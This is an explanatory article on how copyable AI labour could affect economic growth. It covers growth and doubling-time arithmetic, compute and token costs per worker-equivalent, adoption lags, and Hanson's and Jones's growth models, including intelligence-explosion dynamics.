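# Economic growth when AI labour can be copied: doubling times and lessons from past technology adoption

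## What a growth rate, a doubling time and a copyable worker are

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. American output per person grew at a steady 2% or so a year for more than a century, even as electric power, industrial chemistry and the computer arrived, according to *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. They disagree about whether AI would break this pattern if it could do a worker's job. A firm could then add a worker by running another copy of the same software on more hardware, instead of having to find a person whom others had spent two decades raising and training.

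*Copyable labour* here means the work of such systems, and a *worker-equivalent* is the AI running time that does what one full-time person does in a given job. The job must be specified because a system that replaces a translator may be no use for plumbing. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe copyable labour as "labour-like in production, and capital-like in accumulation". It does tasks that would otherwise take a person, but its owner can buy more of it, as a factory owner buys more machines.

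### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the change in a quantity over some period divided by its value at the start. If output grows at an annual rate r, each year multiplies it by 1 + r, and it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Economists often prefer a continuous rate g, which compounds at every instant instead of once a year. The doubling time is then 0.693 / g.

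| Growth rate | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 14 |
| 45% continuous | 1.5 years, or about 18 months | 90 |

Of the growth rates in the table, 3% is ordinary for a whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use the term "explosive growth" for rates from 30%. The last rate, 45%, is a model result from Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The model gives growth of 4.3% a year (a doubling in 16 years) for an economy without machine workers and 45% for the same economy with them, assuming, among other things, that computer prices halve every two years.

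The doubling time depends on whether a source's growth rate is continuous or annual. A continuous rate of 45% compounds to 57% over a year. Someone who mistakes it for an annual rate will calculate a doubling time of 22 months instead of 18.

### Why growth by investment alone fades

To say where growth comes from, economists write output as a function of the things that go into it. In a common version of this *production function*,

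Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a),

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. For example, two identical factories with the same staffing produce twice as much as one.

In a competitive market, the exponents in this particular function also equal the shares of output that go to labour and capital. This is because firms pay each input its *marginal product*, the extra output that one more unit brings. The *labour share* is the part of output that goes to wages, and the capital share is the rest. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put the labour share today at 60%, which makes a equal to 0.4.

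If the number of workers stays the same, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. This is called *diminishing returns*. For example, if an economy with 100 machines has an output of 100, a second hundred machines raises output by 32, to 132. The next two hundred raise it only to 174, an average of 21 per hundred. Returns diminish because four machinists can keep four lathes busy, but a fifth lathe would mostly stand idle.

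Diminishing returns slow growth. Suppose the capital stock starts out worth three years of output, people invest 20% of output every year, and machines never wear out. Capital then grows by 0.20 / 3, or 6.7% a year, and output by 0.4 times that, or 2.7%. Output growth falls to 1.8% by the time capital has doubled, and to 0.7% by the time it has grown tenfold. Real machines do wear out, so eventually replacing them takes all the investment and growth stops.

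Rich economies have escaped this through technology, mostly the kind that lets each worker do work that used to take more people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the standard result that lasting growth in both output per person and wages requires this kind of technology. The 2025 revision puts the improvement at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

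In an economy whose workers are AI systems, growth would not depend on improving technology, because labour would be an *accumulable input*, one that people can increase by investing output. If the numbers stay the same but the three years' worth of output now covers the AI workers as well as the machines around them, investment again makes the stock grow by 6.7% a year. This time workers and machines grow together, so output also grows by 6.7% every year, with no improvement in technology. This growth is not explosive, because the rate stays constant. The rate depends on how much a worker-equivalent costs to build, and a cheaper one would raise it a good deal.

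Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes how the scarce input has changed over time. Before industrialisation it was land, and population could grow until the land could feed no more people. Industrialisation made machines easy to multiply but left labour scarce, which is why wages rose so much. If AI makes labour easy to multiply too, something else will become the scarce input, and Korinek suggests land, raw materials and perhaps energy. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, also describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy, though it notes that new bottlenecks could appear soon after labour stops being one.

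The accumulation also needs funding, and part of that funding is saved from wages, which automation can shrink. In Edhan and Hellman's model, automation sustains itself only once the owners of machines and AI systems save enough from their own income to fund the next round. Before that point, automating too fast can reduce the funding for further automation.

### How easily one task stands in for another

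All of this assumed that an AI worker is as good as a person at everything the economy needs. Usually it will be good at some tasks and bad at others, and how much its weaknesses limit growth depends on the *elasticity of substitution*. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another and buyers raise the relative quantity they use by 2%, the elasticity is two. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the bottom of the scale with left and right shoes, which people buy one to one whatever the prices, so the elasticity is zero. Perfect substitutes are at the top of the scale, because buyers take whichever is cheaper.

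In a simple example, an insurer settles storm damage claims by reading the file and inspecting the house. The two tasks matter equally, and the insurer starts with one unit of each. AI then multiplies the file reading, while the number of inspections stays the same.

| Elasticity between the tasks | Claims settled with 10 times the reading | With 100 times the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
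| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

If the elasticity of substitution between reading and inspection is below one, more reading can raise output only up to a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, that ceiling is twice the original output, and even a million times as much reading would not exceed it, because the amount of inspection limits output. If the people who used to read files retrain as inspectors and double the number of inspections, the ceiling doubles too. Above an elasticity of one, output can rise without limit as reading increases.

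Whether investment alone can keep an economy growing also depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that it is no more than one today, so growth from investment alone fades. Their central question is whether AI will raise it above one.

More than one elasticity is involved here, and they are easy to confuse. Korinek and colleagues let a machine fully replace a person within a single piece of work, such as one contract review, but set the elasticity across pieces of work at 0.5. An AI system can be a perfect substitute for the claims reader, for example, while the insurer still has to wait for an inspector. Edhan and Hellman combine human and artificial labour with an elasticity above one. Both values are modelling choices, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates for tasks fall on either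 side of one.

### What one more copy costs

Developing an AI system and running another copy of it are separate expenses. Korinek put the cost of training a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars at the end of 2024. If training costs $500 million, that is $50,000 per copy when spread over 10,000 copies, and $50 per copy over ten million. The *marginal cost*, which is the cost of running one more copy, excluding development, is roughly the same in both cases. Human training can't be shared this way, because every new doctor has to go through medical school. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that developers can also choose their best system to copy, whereas an employer of people has to accept a range of talent and temperament.

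Copying the file costs almost nothing, but each copy needs chips to run on and electricity to power them before it can do any work. For physical work, it also needs a robot or another machine it can control. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) therefore counts computing hardware and robots as physical capital, which produces output only when combined with instructions from a person or an AI system.

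Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing and electricity for one worker-equivalent would cost about $15,000 in 2023 prices. They based this on a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second and an assumption that software would use hardware as efficiently as the brain does. With a guess ten times higher, which they also consider possible, the figure is $150,000 and their case for explosive growth at 2023 prices no longer holds. They left out robots, which cost on the order of $100,000 each for industrial jobs like spot welding. They also left out the effect of a surge in demand on chip prices, so the cost of one more copy is a poor guide to the cost of a hundred million more.

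Whether anyone runs the extra copy depends on how its cost compares with the wage. An AI system that does a $60,000-a-year job perfectly but costs $200,000 a year to run has no buyers. If the cost falls to $50,000, employers have a reason to switch, even though the system is no more capable.

### From capability to output

A capable system can exist for years without affecting the economic statistics. Its effect depends on *adoption* (who uses it), *intensity* (how much of the suitable work they give it) and *productivity* (what its use adds to output per hour). Korinek and colleagues build their scenarios from a similar breakdown, with separate assumptions for which tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how large the gain is per task.

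A large time saving on individual tasks can become a small one across an industry. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can help with 40% of an industry's work, half the firms have it, those firms use it for 30% of the work it suits, and it saves 20% of the time on each task. Multiplying these four shares gives a saving of 1.2% of the industry's working hours. If 90% of firms had the same software and used it for 90% of the work it suits, the saving would be 6.5%. The saved hours add to output only if firms find something useful to do with them, which is one reason for a *productivity lag* between adopting a technology and seeing a measurable gain.

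Korinek and colleagues work out scenarios for 2030 that vary just as widely. In the mildest, American output is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme, it is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios, which leave out rapid advances in robotics.

Adoption itself tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few users try the technology, others learn from them and the number climbs quickly, and then growth slows as the remaining non-users turn out to be the ones with the least to gain or the most in their way. The simplest formula for this, the logistic curve, makes new adoption in each period proportional to the share of users who already have the technology times the share who do not. With a growth constant of 0.3 a year and a midpoint in year 15 (both picked for illustration), it looks like this:

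```
Year   Share of possible users
  0      1%  #
  5      5%  ##
 10     18%  #######
 15     50%  ####################
 20     82%  #################################
 25     95%  ######################################
 30     99%  ########################################
```

In this example, the *adoption lag* to half of all possible users is 15 years. Early on, the number of users doubles about every 2.3 years. A forecast that extended that pace from year 5 would have all possible users adopting the technology by year 15, when only half have done so. A licensing rule or a union contract can also make adoption level off well below 100%. Intensity of use follows its own curve, which usually runs later.

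Clancy and Besiroglu disagree mostly about this part of the problem. Clancy accepts Besiroglu's account of what the growth models imply once AI can do everything a worker does, but he thinks explosive growth is much less likely. Both define it as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Clancy gives it a 10% to 20% chance, and Besiroglu gives it 65%. Clancy's estimate is lower because he expects many obstacles to add up, including drug trials, planning permission, professional licences, scarce materials and customers who want a human being. Besiroglu expects people to overcome most of these obstacles because so much money is at stake.

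Taking a side requires estimating how fast an economy with copyable labour could grow, given what a copy costs and how quickly people can build the chips, power plants and robots it needs. It also requires estimating how much of that growth adoption would allow.

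## How to count the copies and what each one costs

The number of AI workers an economy can run depends on its chips, its software and the job. As a formula,

N = C × e / w.

N is the number of worker-equivalents, C is the computing capacity available to run them, e is the efficiency of the software, and w is the computing that one worker's job requires when e equals one. If better software does the same work with half the operations, e rises from one to two and N doubles without any new chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also multiplies capacity by efficiency to count automated AI researchers.

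When two quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so their doubling times combine as 1/T = 1/T1 + 1/T2. If hardware capacity doubles every 10 months and software efficiency doubles every 8, the combined growth each month is 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.225 of a doubling. The number of worker-equivalents then doubles in 1 / 0.225, or about 4.4 months. If the computing required for the job is also rising, its growth rate must be subtracted from the total.

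### What one worker requires

Direct measurements of w are scarce, so estimators often start from the human brain's computing power, as Erdil and Besiroglu did. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, had the same central figure in 2020, 10^15 operations a second (one petaFLOP/s), with a range from 10^13 to 10^17.

In a cost example from 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips performs about 30 petaFLOP/s and costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. The server can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one worker needs an average of only 0.23 petaFLOP/s and the server replaces about 130 workers. At $70,000 each, those workers earn $9.1 million a year, so the server pays for itself in 0.047 years, or 17 days. The payback stated in the example is about a week, which doesn't follow from these inputs.

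That discrepancy is trivial compared with the uncertainty about how much computing the brain does. If the job takes a hundred times as much computing, which Carlsmith's range allows, the server replaces only 1.3 workers, whose combined earnings are $91,000 a year. The server then takes 4.7 years to pay for itself, and by then the chips may well be obsolete.

Physical work also needs a robot. The example assumes the robot's body costs $30,000, which is a guess at the price under mass production, since humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A robot that works every hour of the year at $30 an hour does $263,000 worth of work, enough to pay for its body in six weeks. The robot also needs computing. If it needs one petaFLOP/s, a thirtieth of a server's capacity, the computing adds $14,000 and the payback time rises to two months. If it needs 100 petaFLOP/s,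 the computing costs $1.4 million, the payback time is 5.5 years, and the body is only 2% of the total cost.

| Computing per human brain | Workers per server | Server payback | Robot payback, including its computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 petaFLOP/s | 13,000 | 4 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1 petaFLOP/s | 130 | 17 days | 2 months |
| 10 petaFLOP/s | 13 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 100 petaFLOP/s | 1.3 | 4.7 years | 5.5 years |

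The payback time also depends on how many hours a robot works. A robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed does $60,000 worth of work a year, and takes six months to earn back the cost of its body alone.

These paybacks leave out electricity, repairs and supervision, so renting is a stricter test. At $2.50 per chip-hour, with the chips busy 80% of the time, a server brings in about $140,000 a year in rent. That is roughly $1,100 per worker-equivalent if matching a brain takes one petaFLOP/s. If it takes 100 petaFLOP/s, the rent is $108,000 per worker-equivalent, and an employer would keep a person paid $70,000 instead. The rent equals that person's pay at about 65 petaFLOP/s.

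The same inputs give a count for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. At one petaFLOP/s per brain, that capacity would support about 240 million worker-equivalents, more than everyone employed in the United States. At 100 petaFLOP/s, it would support 2.4 million. Both counts are upper limits for the brain figure used, because companies use many of the chips to train new models, real workloads fall short of a server's peak speed, and a chip can't replace a worker whose job the software can't do.

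### How fast capacity and efficiency are growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

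Those figures describe new capacity, whereas C depends on the whole stock. In 2025 the stock tripled while additions grew by a factor of 2.7, according to Epoch AI. If additions now grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and no chips are retired, the stock will grow by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, so its doubling time will also approach nine months. Ignoring retirements makes little difference for now because, as Epoch AI points out, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted for ever.

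Counting chips can understate the growth in computing power. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Using one company's growth rate can also overstate the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about a fourfold rise each year, faster than the world total, and OpenAI can't increase its share of the world's chips indefinitely.

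Efficiency is much harder to estimate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give the most relevant estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They tracked the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model, competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. After removing the effect of falling hardware prices, they attribute a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year to better algorithms. Tadepalli reports a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 times for this figure, which is wide partly because the estimate rests on a small set of models over a short period.

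Other estimates concern training. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved every 8.4 months. This rate can't go straight into the formula, because more efficient training doesn't always make a model cheaper to run. If developers learn to train a model of the same size on half the data, they halve the training computation, but each copy needs as many chips as before. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which model size, and with it running cost, rises with the square root of training computation. Under that rule, halving the training computation every 8.4 months halves running costs only every 17 months.

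Another training estimate is far lower. In it, most past gains come from changes that help mainly in very large training runs, and everything else adds about 9% a year. Tadepalli pools this estimate with three others to get a central rate of 2.5 times a year. The table combines his central rate, the ends of his range and the 9% figure with computing capacity that doubles every nine months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time of efficiency | Doubling time of worker-equivalents |
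|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 92 months | 8.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 6.2 months |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 7.5 times | 4 months | 2.8 months |

In the central case, the number of potential workers grows more than sixfold a year. This rate is extrapolated from recent trends, and it holds only while chip factories and power plants can expand fast enough to support it.

### Why tokens and finished tasks give different prices

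Looking at what AI companies charge for a piece of work avoids the brain comparison. They usually charge by the *token*, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads.

A token is a poor unit of labour. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), about 90% of the tokens were text that the model had already read and the seller had stored, and these made up 27% of the spending. The model's own output was under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also reports that token use varied widely between runs, and that runs using more tokens did not succeed more often. Dividing a company's token total by the number of words a person writes in a day would overstate the equivalent number of workers, because much of the total is text being reread.

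The price of a token can also fall without the work getting cheaper. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, existing models' prices fell by only about 7% a year, but new models offered more capability at similar prices. Adjusting for this, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). In the central estimate, the whole decline happened in 2025.

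Newer models often use more tokens because many write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as they grew larger and reasoned for longer. An employer can therefore get last year's quality for a fraction of last year's price, but may pay several times more than last year for the newest model.

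Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. An August version of the paper reported a result, but Zhu withdrew it in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The resulting intervals include both rises and falls in price. Emberson and Roodman, of Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, too few to test it.

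So the studies disagree less than they appear to. Zhu has not shown that the price of a task stayed level, and his index averages across the market, while the other two studies track the cheapest way to reach a given standard. The cheapest adequate model is the better guide for counting copies, because an employer can switch to it. That favours the estimates of faster decline, at least for work that resembles the benchmarks. But token prices were flat in early 2026, which is a reason not to assume a 5- to 10-fold fall every year.

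The philosopher Toby Ord worries that running costs will be a lasting burden because they recur with every use. Epoch AI replies that the burden may not last, since the cost of any given capability falls quickly.

The choice of model can affect costs more than a year or two of falling prices. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about data, one run cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, an open-weight model, at October 2026 list prices. If an analyst handled ten such questions a day for 230 days, a year of the same work would cost about $19,500 with GPT-6 Astra and $130 with GLM, though GLM is better value only if its answers are good enough.

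### From a price to the cost of a worker

Those sums also treat every run as a success. Published costs often leave out failures too. The figures in *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that build three-dimensional scenes by writing code, cover only the final successful attempt at each task. The cost figures in *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI systems for professional work, leave out runs with recorded errors and tasks that no run completed. This may be fine for comparing models, but an employer has to pay for the failed runs as well.

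Suppose a run costs $2, half the runs fail, and a person on $35 an hour spends six minutes checking each result. Each run costs $5.50 including the check, so each usable result costs $11. If the price of computing falls tenfold, the cost per usable result falls only to $7.40, because checking still costs $3.50 per run. Forecasting a tenfold fall in the whole $11 would give $1.10.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accounts for both failure and cost by looking for the longest task, measured by the time a person would take, that a model has a better than even chance of completing within a budget. The budgets range from 1/4 to 1/32 of what the person would cost. Models fail more often at longer tasks, but when they succeed they are more likely to stay within budget. Redwood therefore estimates the probability of success and the probability that a success stays within budget, then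 multiplies the two.

Even a correct price per finished task may be far from the marginal cost. The server in the example draws about 12 kilowatts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $1 an hour, while its eight chips together rent for $20 an hour. If the owner has idle chips, running another copy costs little more than the electricity. If all the chips are busy, it also costs the owner the $20 an hour that a customer would have paid. Zhu notes that some sellers subsidise their prices to win customers, so list prices can also be too low.

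Scarcity would matter most if the optimistic inputs were right. If one server could replace $9.1 million of wages a year, employers would bid against each other for it, and its rent could rise to as much as 65 times the current $140,000. Most of the savings would then go to chip owners, and five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Employers would pay almost as much for an AI worker as for a person until manufacturers had built enough servers to bring the rent down.

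## How to turn copies into a rate of growth

To get a growth rate from a count of AI workers, we also have to account for the buildings, vehicles and power lines that the economy must make for them. Hanson's 2001 model, the source of the 45% growth rate in the first section, combines these in one equation simple enough to work by hand.

### Growth from cheaper machine workers

Hanson starts from a production function much like the one in the first section, but he separates computers from other capital because their price falls so much faster. His machine workers are computers too, so they get cheaper at the same rate. When growth is steady, output grows at

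g = (gA + h × gH + c × d) / (1 − k − c).

Here g is the growth rate of output, gA is the growth rate of general technology, gH is the growth rate of the human population, and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. The exponents in the production function are h for human labour, k for capital other than computers, and c for computers. All the rates are continuous.

The top of the fraction is growth from outside the model, through better technology, more people and cheaper computers. The bottom accounts for reinvestment. If output rises by 1% and people invest the same share of it as before, capital and computers also rise by 1%. That adds another (k + c)% to output, part of which people invest again. Together, these rounds multiply the initial growth by 1 / (1 − k − c).

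Hanson sets h at 0.25, k at 0.5 and c at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d equal to 0.693 / 2, or 34.7%. Without machine workers,

g = (0.010 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3%,

and output doubles in 16 years. Once machines can fill any job, the exponent on human labour passes to computers, so h falls to zero and c rises to 0.27:

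g = (0.010 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45%.

Output then doubles in 18 months. The numerator is five times as large as before because falling prices now affect labour as well as ordinary computers. The reinvestment multiplier has also roughly doubled, from 2.1 to 4.3.

Some customers may insist on human workers, if only for the status. If such jobs keep h at 0.05, growth is 31% and the doubling time is 27 months. Reserving a fifth of labour's original role for people therefore cuts the growth rate by almost a third.

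The assumption about computer prices matters far more. The first row below gives Hanson's own case, and the other two apply his equation to slower price declines.

| Computer prices | Growth without machine workers | Growth with machine workers | Doubling time with machine workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every two years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| Halve every four years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
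| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

In this model, falling prices alone or machine workers alone raise growth from 2.9% to 4.3%. Together they raise it to 45%, and 41 of those 45 percentage points come from the price term, so the fast growth depends on the workforce getting 29% cheaper every year.

But a second assumption lowers the estimated growth rate. Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, so an economy that doubles its workers, computers and other capital raises output by just 71%. He chose these values to keep the model conservative and prevent growth from accelerating for ever. If he raises all the exponents by a fifth and slows the growth of technology to keep the starting growth rate about the same, the doubling time with machine workers falls below six months.

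Trammell and Korinek use a related model in which land and other natural resources are the only fixed input, with a 5% share of output. They chose that share because natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend. The reinvestment multiplier is then 1 / 0.05, or 20, so technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20% a year even if machines never get cheaper. The finding that falling prices account for nine-tenths of growth therefore depends on Hanson's exponents. With a smaller fixed input, growth relies much less on falling prices.

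In the 45% case, the number of machine workers grows faster than output, at g + d, or about 80% a year, and doubles every 10 months. Each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and in a competitive market pay for the jobs that machines can do falls as fast as computer prices. Hanson points out that people's incomes could still rise quickly if they owned a steady share of the capital.

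The same accounting can start from a count of copies. In the central case of the previous section, the number of potential workers doubled every 4.5 months. If those copies did nearly all the work, the stock of ordinary computers grew just as quickly and other capital kept pace with output, output would double about every 8 months. That pace could not last long, because spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Hanson's model also assumes that investors can create new capital instantly and never have to replace it, whereas a real chip factory takes years to build.

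### Growth from more ideas

The model so far assumes that technology improves at a fixed pace however many workers there are, but some of the copies could do research. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves and computers get cheaper with production experience. Growth in this version is extremely sensitive to h. Lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, compared with 14 years when technology improves at a fixed pace. At 0.24, growth never settles at a steady rate but keeps accelerating.

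The usual way to model this link is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

The left side is how much technology, A, improves per unit of time. L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

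Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × L^λ / A^β, which falls as technology advances unless the number of researchers keeps rising. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. Economists call the model *semi-endogenous* because research within the model produces the growth, but sustaining that growth requires population growth, which is set outside the model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third, so the number of researchers must grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

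AI could remove the reliance on population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the standard substitution, which lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software. The research workforce is then computing capacity times efficiency, L = C × A, much as in the formula for counting copies. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Every improvement in the software now adds researchers who can look for the next one. If computing capacity stays fixed, growth depends on the exponent r = 1 + λ − β. It is slower than exponential if r is below one, exponential if r equals one, and faster than exponential if r is above one. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, or 87% as long when r = 1.2.

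The table starts each case with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Exponent r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 years in total. In the equation, A becomes infinite at that point, which mathematicians call a *singularity*.

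For r to exceed one, λ must exceed β. The economy-wide ratio of λ to β is only one third, but Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why it could be higher for AI. According to Ekerdt and Wu, researchers' average ability has fallen as their numbers have grown, and correcting for this raises the ratio to three fifths. Developers who copy their best system would avoid this decline. In semiconductors, the workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a ratio of about five if advances elsewhere contributed nothing. Eth and Davidson's estimates for AI software imply a ratio above one. These figures make r > 1 believable for chips and AI software, but they are weak evidence for it in medicine or construction.

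Extra researchers might not help much, however, for several reasons. Some experiments can't start until earlier ones have produced results, which could cap the growth rate however many researchers there are. A firm that invents something profits from it only until a rival invents something better, so faster invention reduces the reward for inventing. And some knowledge comes only from making and selling things, so millions of virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce it. Trammell and Korinek discuss models of all these effects, and the existing estimates can't rule them out. Bloom and colleagues, for instance, could estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not whether both numbers are high or both are low. If λ is very low, adding many more AI researchers would barely speed up progress.

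If AI automated only research and λ/β stayed at one third, the long-run effect would be small. Technology would grow at half the rate of population instead of a third, or 0.5% a year instead of 0.33% if population grew by 1%. Technology growth could still surge temporarily by a large amount. Less than 2% of American output goes on information-processing equipment, so investors could expand the automated research workforce a great deal before chip production limited it. If the surge led to machines that could also do production work, its effects would be permanent.

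### Why growth can accelerate without reaching infinity

A developer has to train, test and install a better AI system before it can help with research, but an equation such as dA/dt = k × A^1.2 assumes that each improvement speeds up the next one immediately. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the *generation time*. A round may take seconds when an AI system rewrites the software tools around itself, months when developers improve how they train a model, and decades when engineers design a successor to today's chip-printing machines.

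Each round adds a finite amount, so AI capability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. The generation time must shrink towards zero, and fast enough for the total to stay finite. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double computer speeds in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, however much each round achieved. Ord also proves the converse, that if infinitely many rounds do fit, the same small gain in each one is enough for a singularity.

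A minimum generation time keeps A finite in the example with r = 1.2. Suppose a round can at most double A and can't take less than three months. The eleventh doubling takes three months, and so does each one after it, so A then grows exponentially, at 16-fold a year. At 7.7 years, when the original equation gives infinity, A is somewhat more than 100,000 times its starting value.

Growth can also keep accelerating without a singularity. Suppose each round takes a year, but the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4 and the third by 16. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, and keeps falling towards zero. This is faster than any exponential, yet A is finite on every date because only one round happens each year. Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but never singular as the default for feedback loops with real delays. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then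 30% is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't establish that a singularity is coming.

The A in his paper is AI capability, but the argument also applies to economic output, since a new factory needs time before it can help build the next one. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI takes over research, become a fast exponential when the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off. He doesn't find this especially reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

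### What it takes to reach 30% a year

Most economists in this debate ask whether growth could exceed 30% a year, the rate that counts as explosive, and do not forecast infinite growth. Hanson's cases fall on both sides of this threshold, though it has no special role in the equations. The 45% case, which is 57% as an annual rate, is well above it. The case with some jobs reserved for people comes to 36%. If computer prices halve every four years, growth is 28% a year, just below the threshold. Reaching 30% requires prices to halve every 3.7 years or faster.

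Tom Davidson used the 30% threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that such growth before 2100 was plausible but far from certain. In his account, for most of history more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output, so growth accelerated. Then families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and extra output no longer produced extra workers. AI that could replace people in nearly all tasks would restore the link between output and labour.

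Erdil and Besiroglu came to a similar view two years later. Besides the restored link, they stressed how quickly an AI workforce could expand and how much output rapid automation could add. They assessed nine objections and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they too were not highly confident, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

Trammell and Korinek give conditions for faster growth instead of probabilities. If machines can replace people in production, including the production of more machines, growth should rise sharply even without automated research. By the first section's arithmetic, which ignores wear, an economy that invests 20% of its output would need those investments to pay for themselves in about nine months to grow by 30% a year. That calculation must include the cost of everything the AI workers need. The previous section's figure of 17 days is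 far too short because it covers only a server, and it also assumes today's wages, which might not last.

They also argue that production would eventually be automated even if machines never got cheaper. As long as someone can build a machine worker at some price, rising human wages will eventually make it worth buying. If wages rise by 2% a year, a $60,000 salary will exceed the cost of a $200,000-a-year machine after about 61 years.

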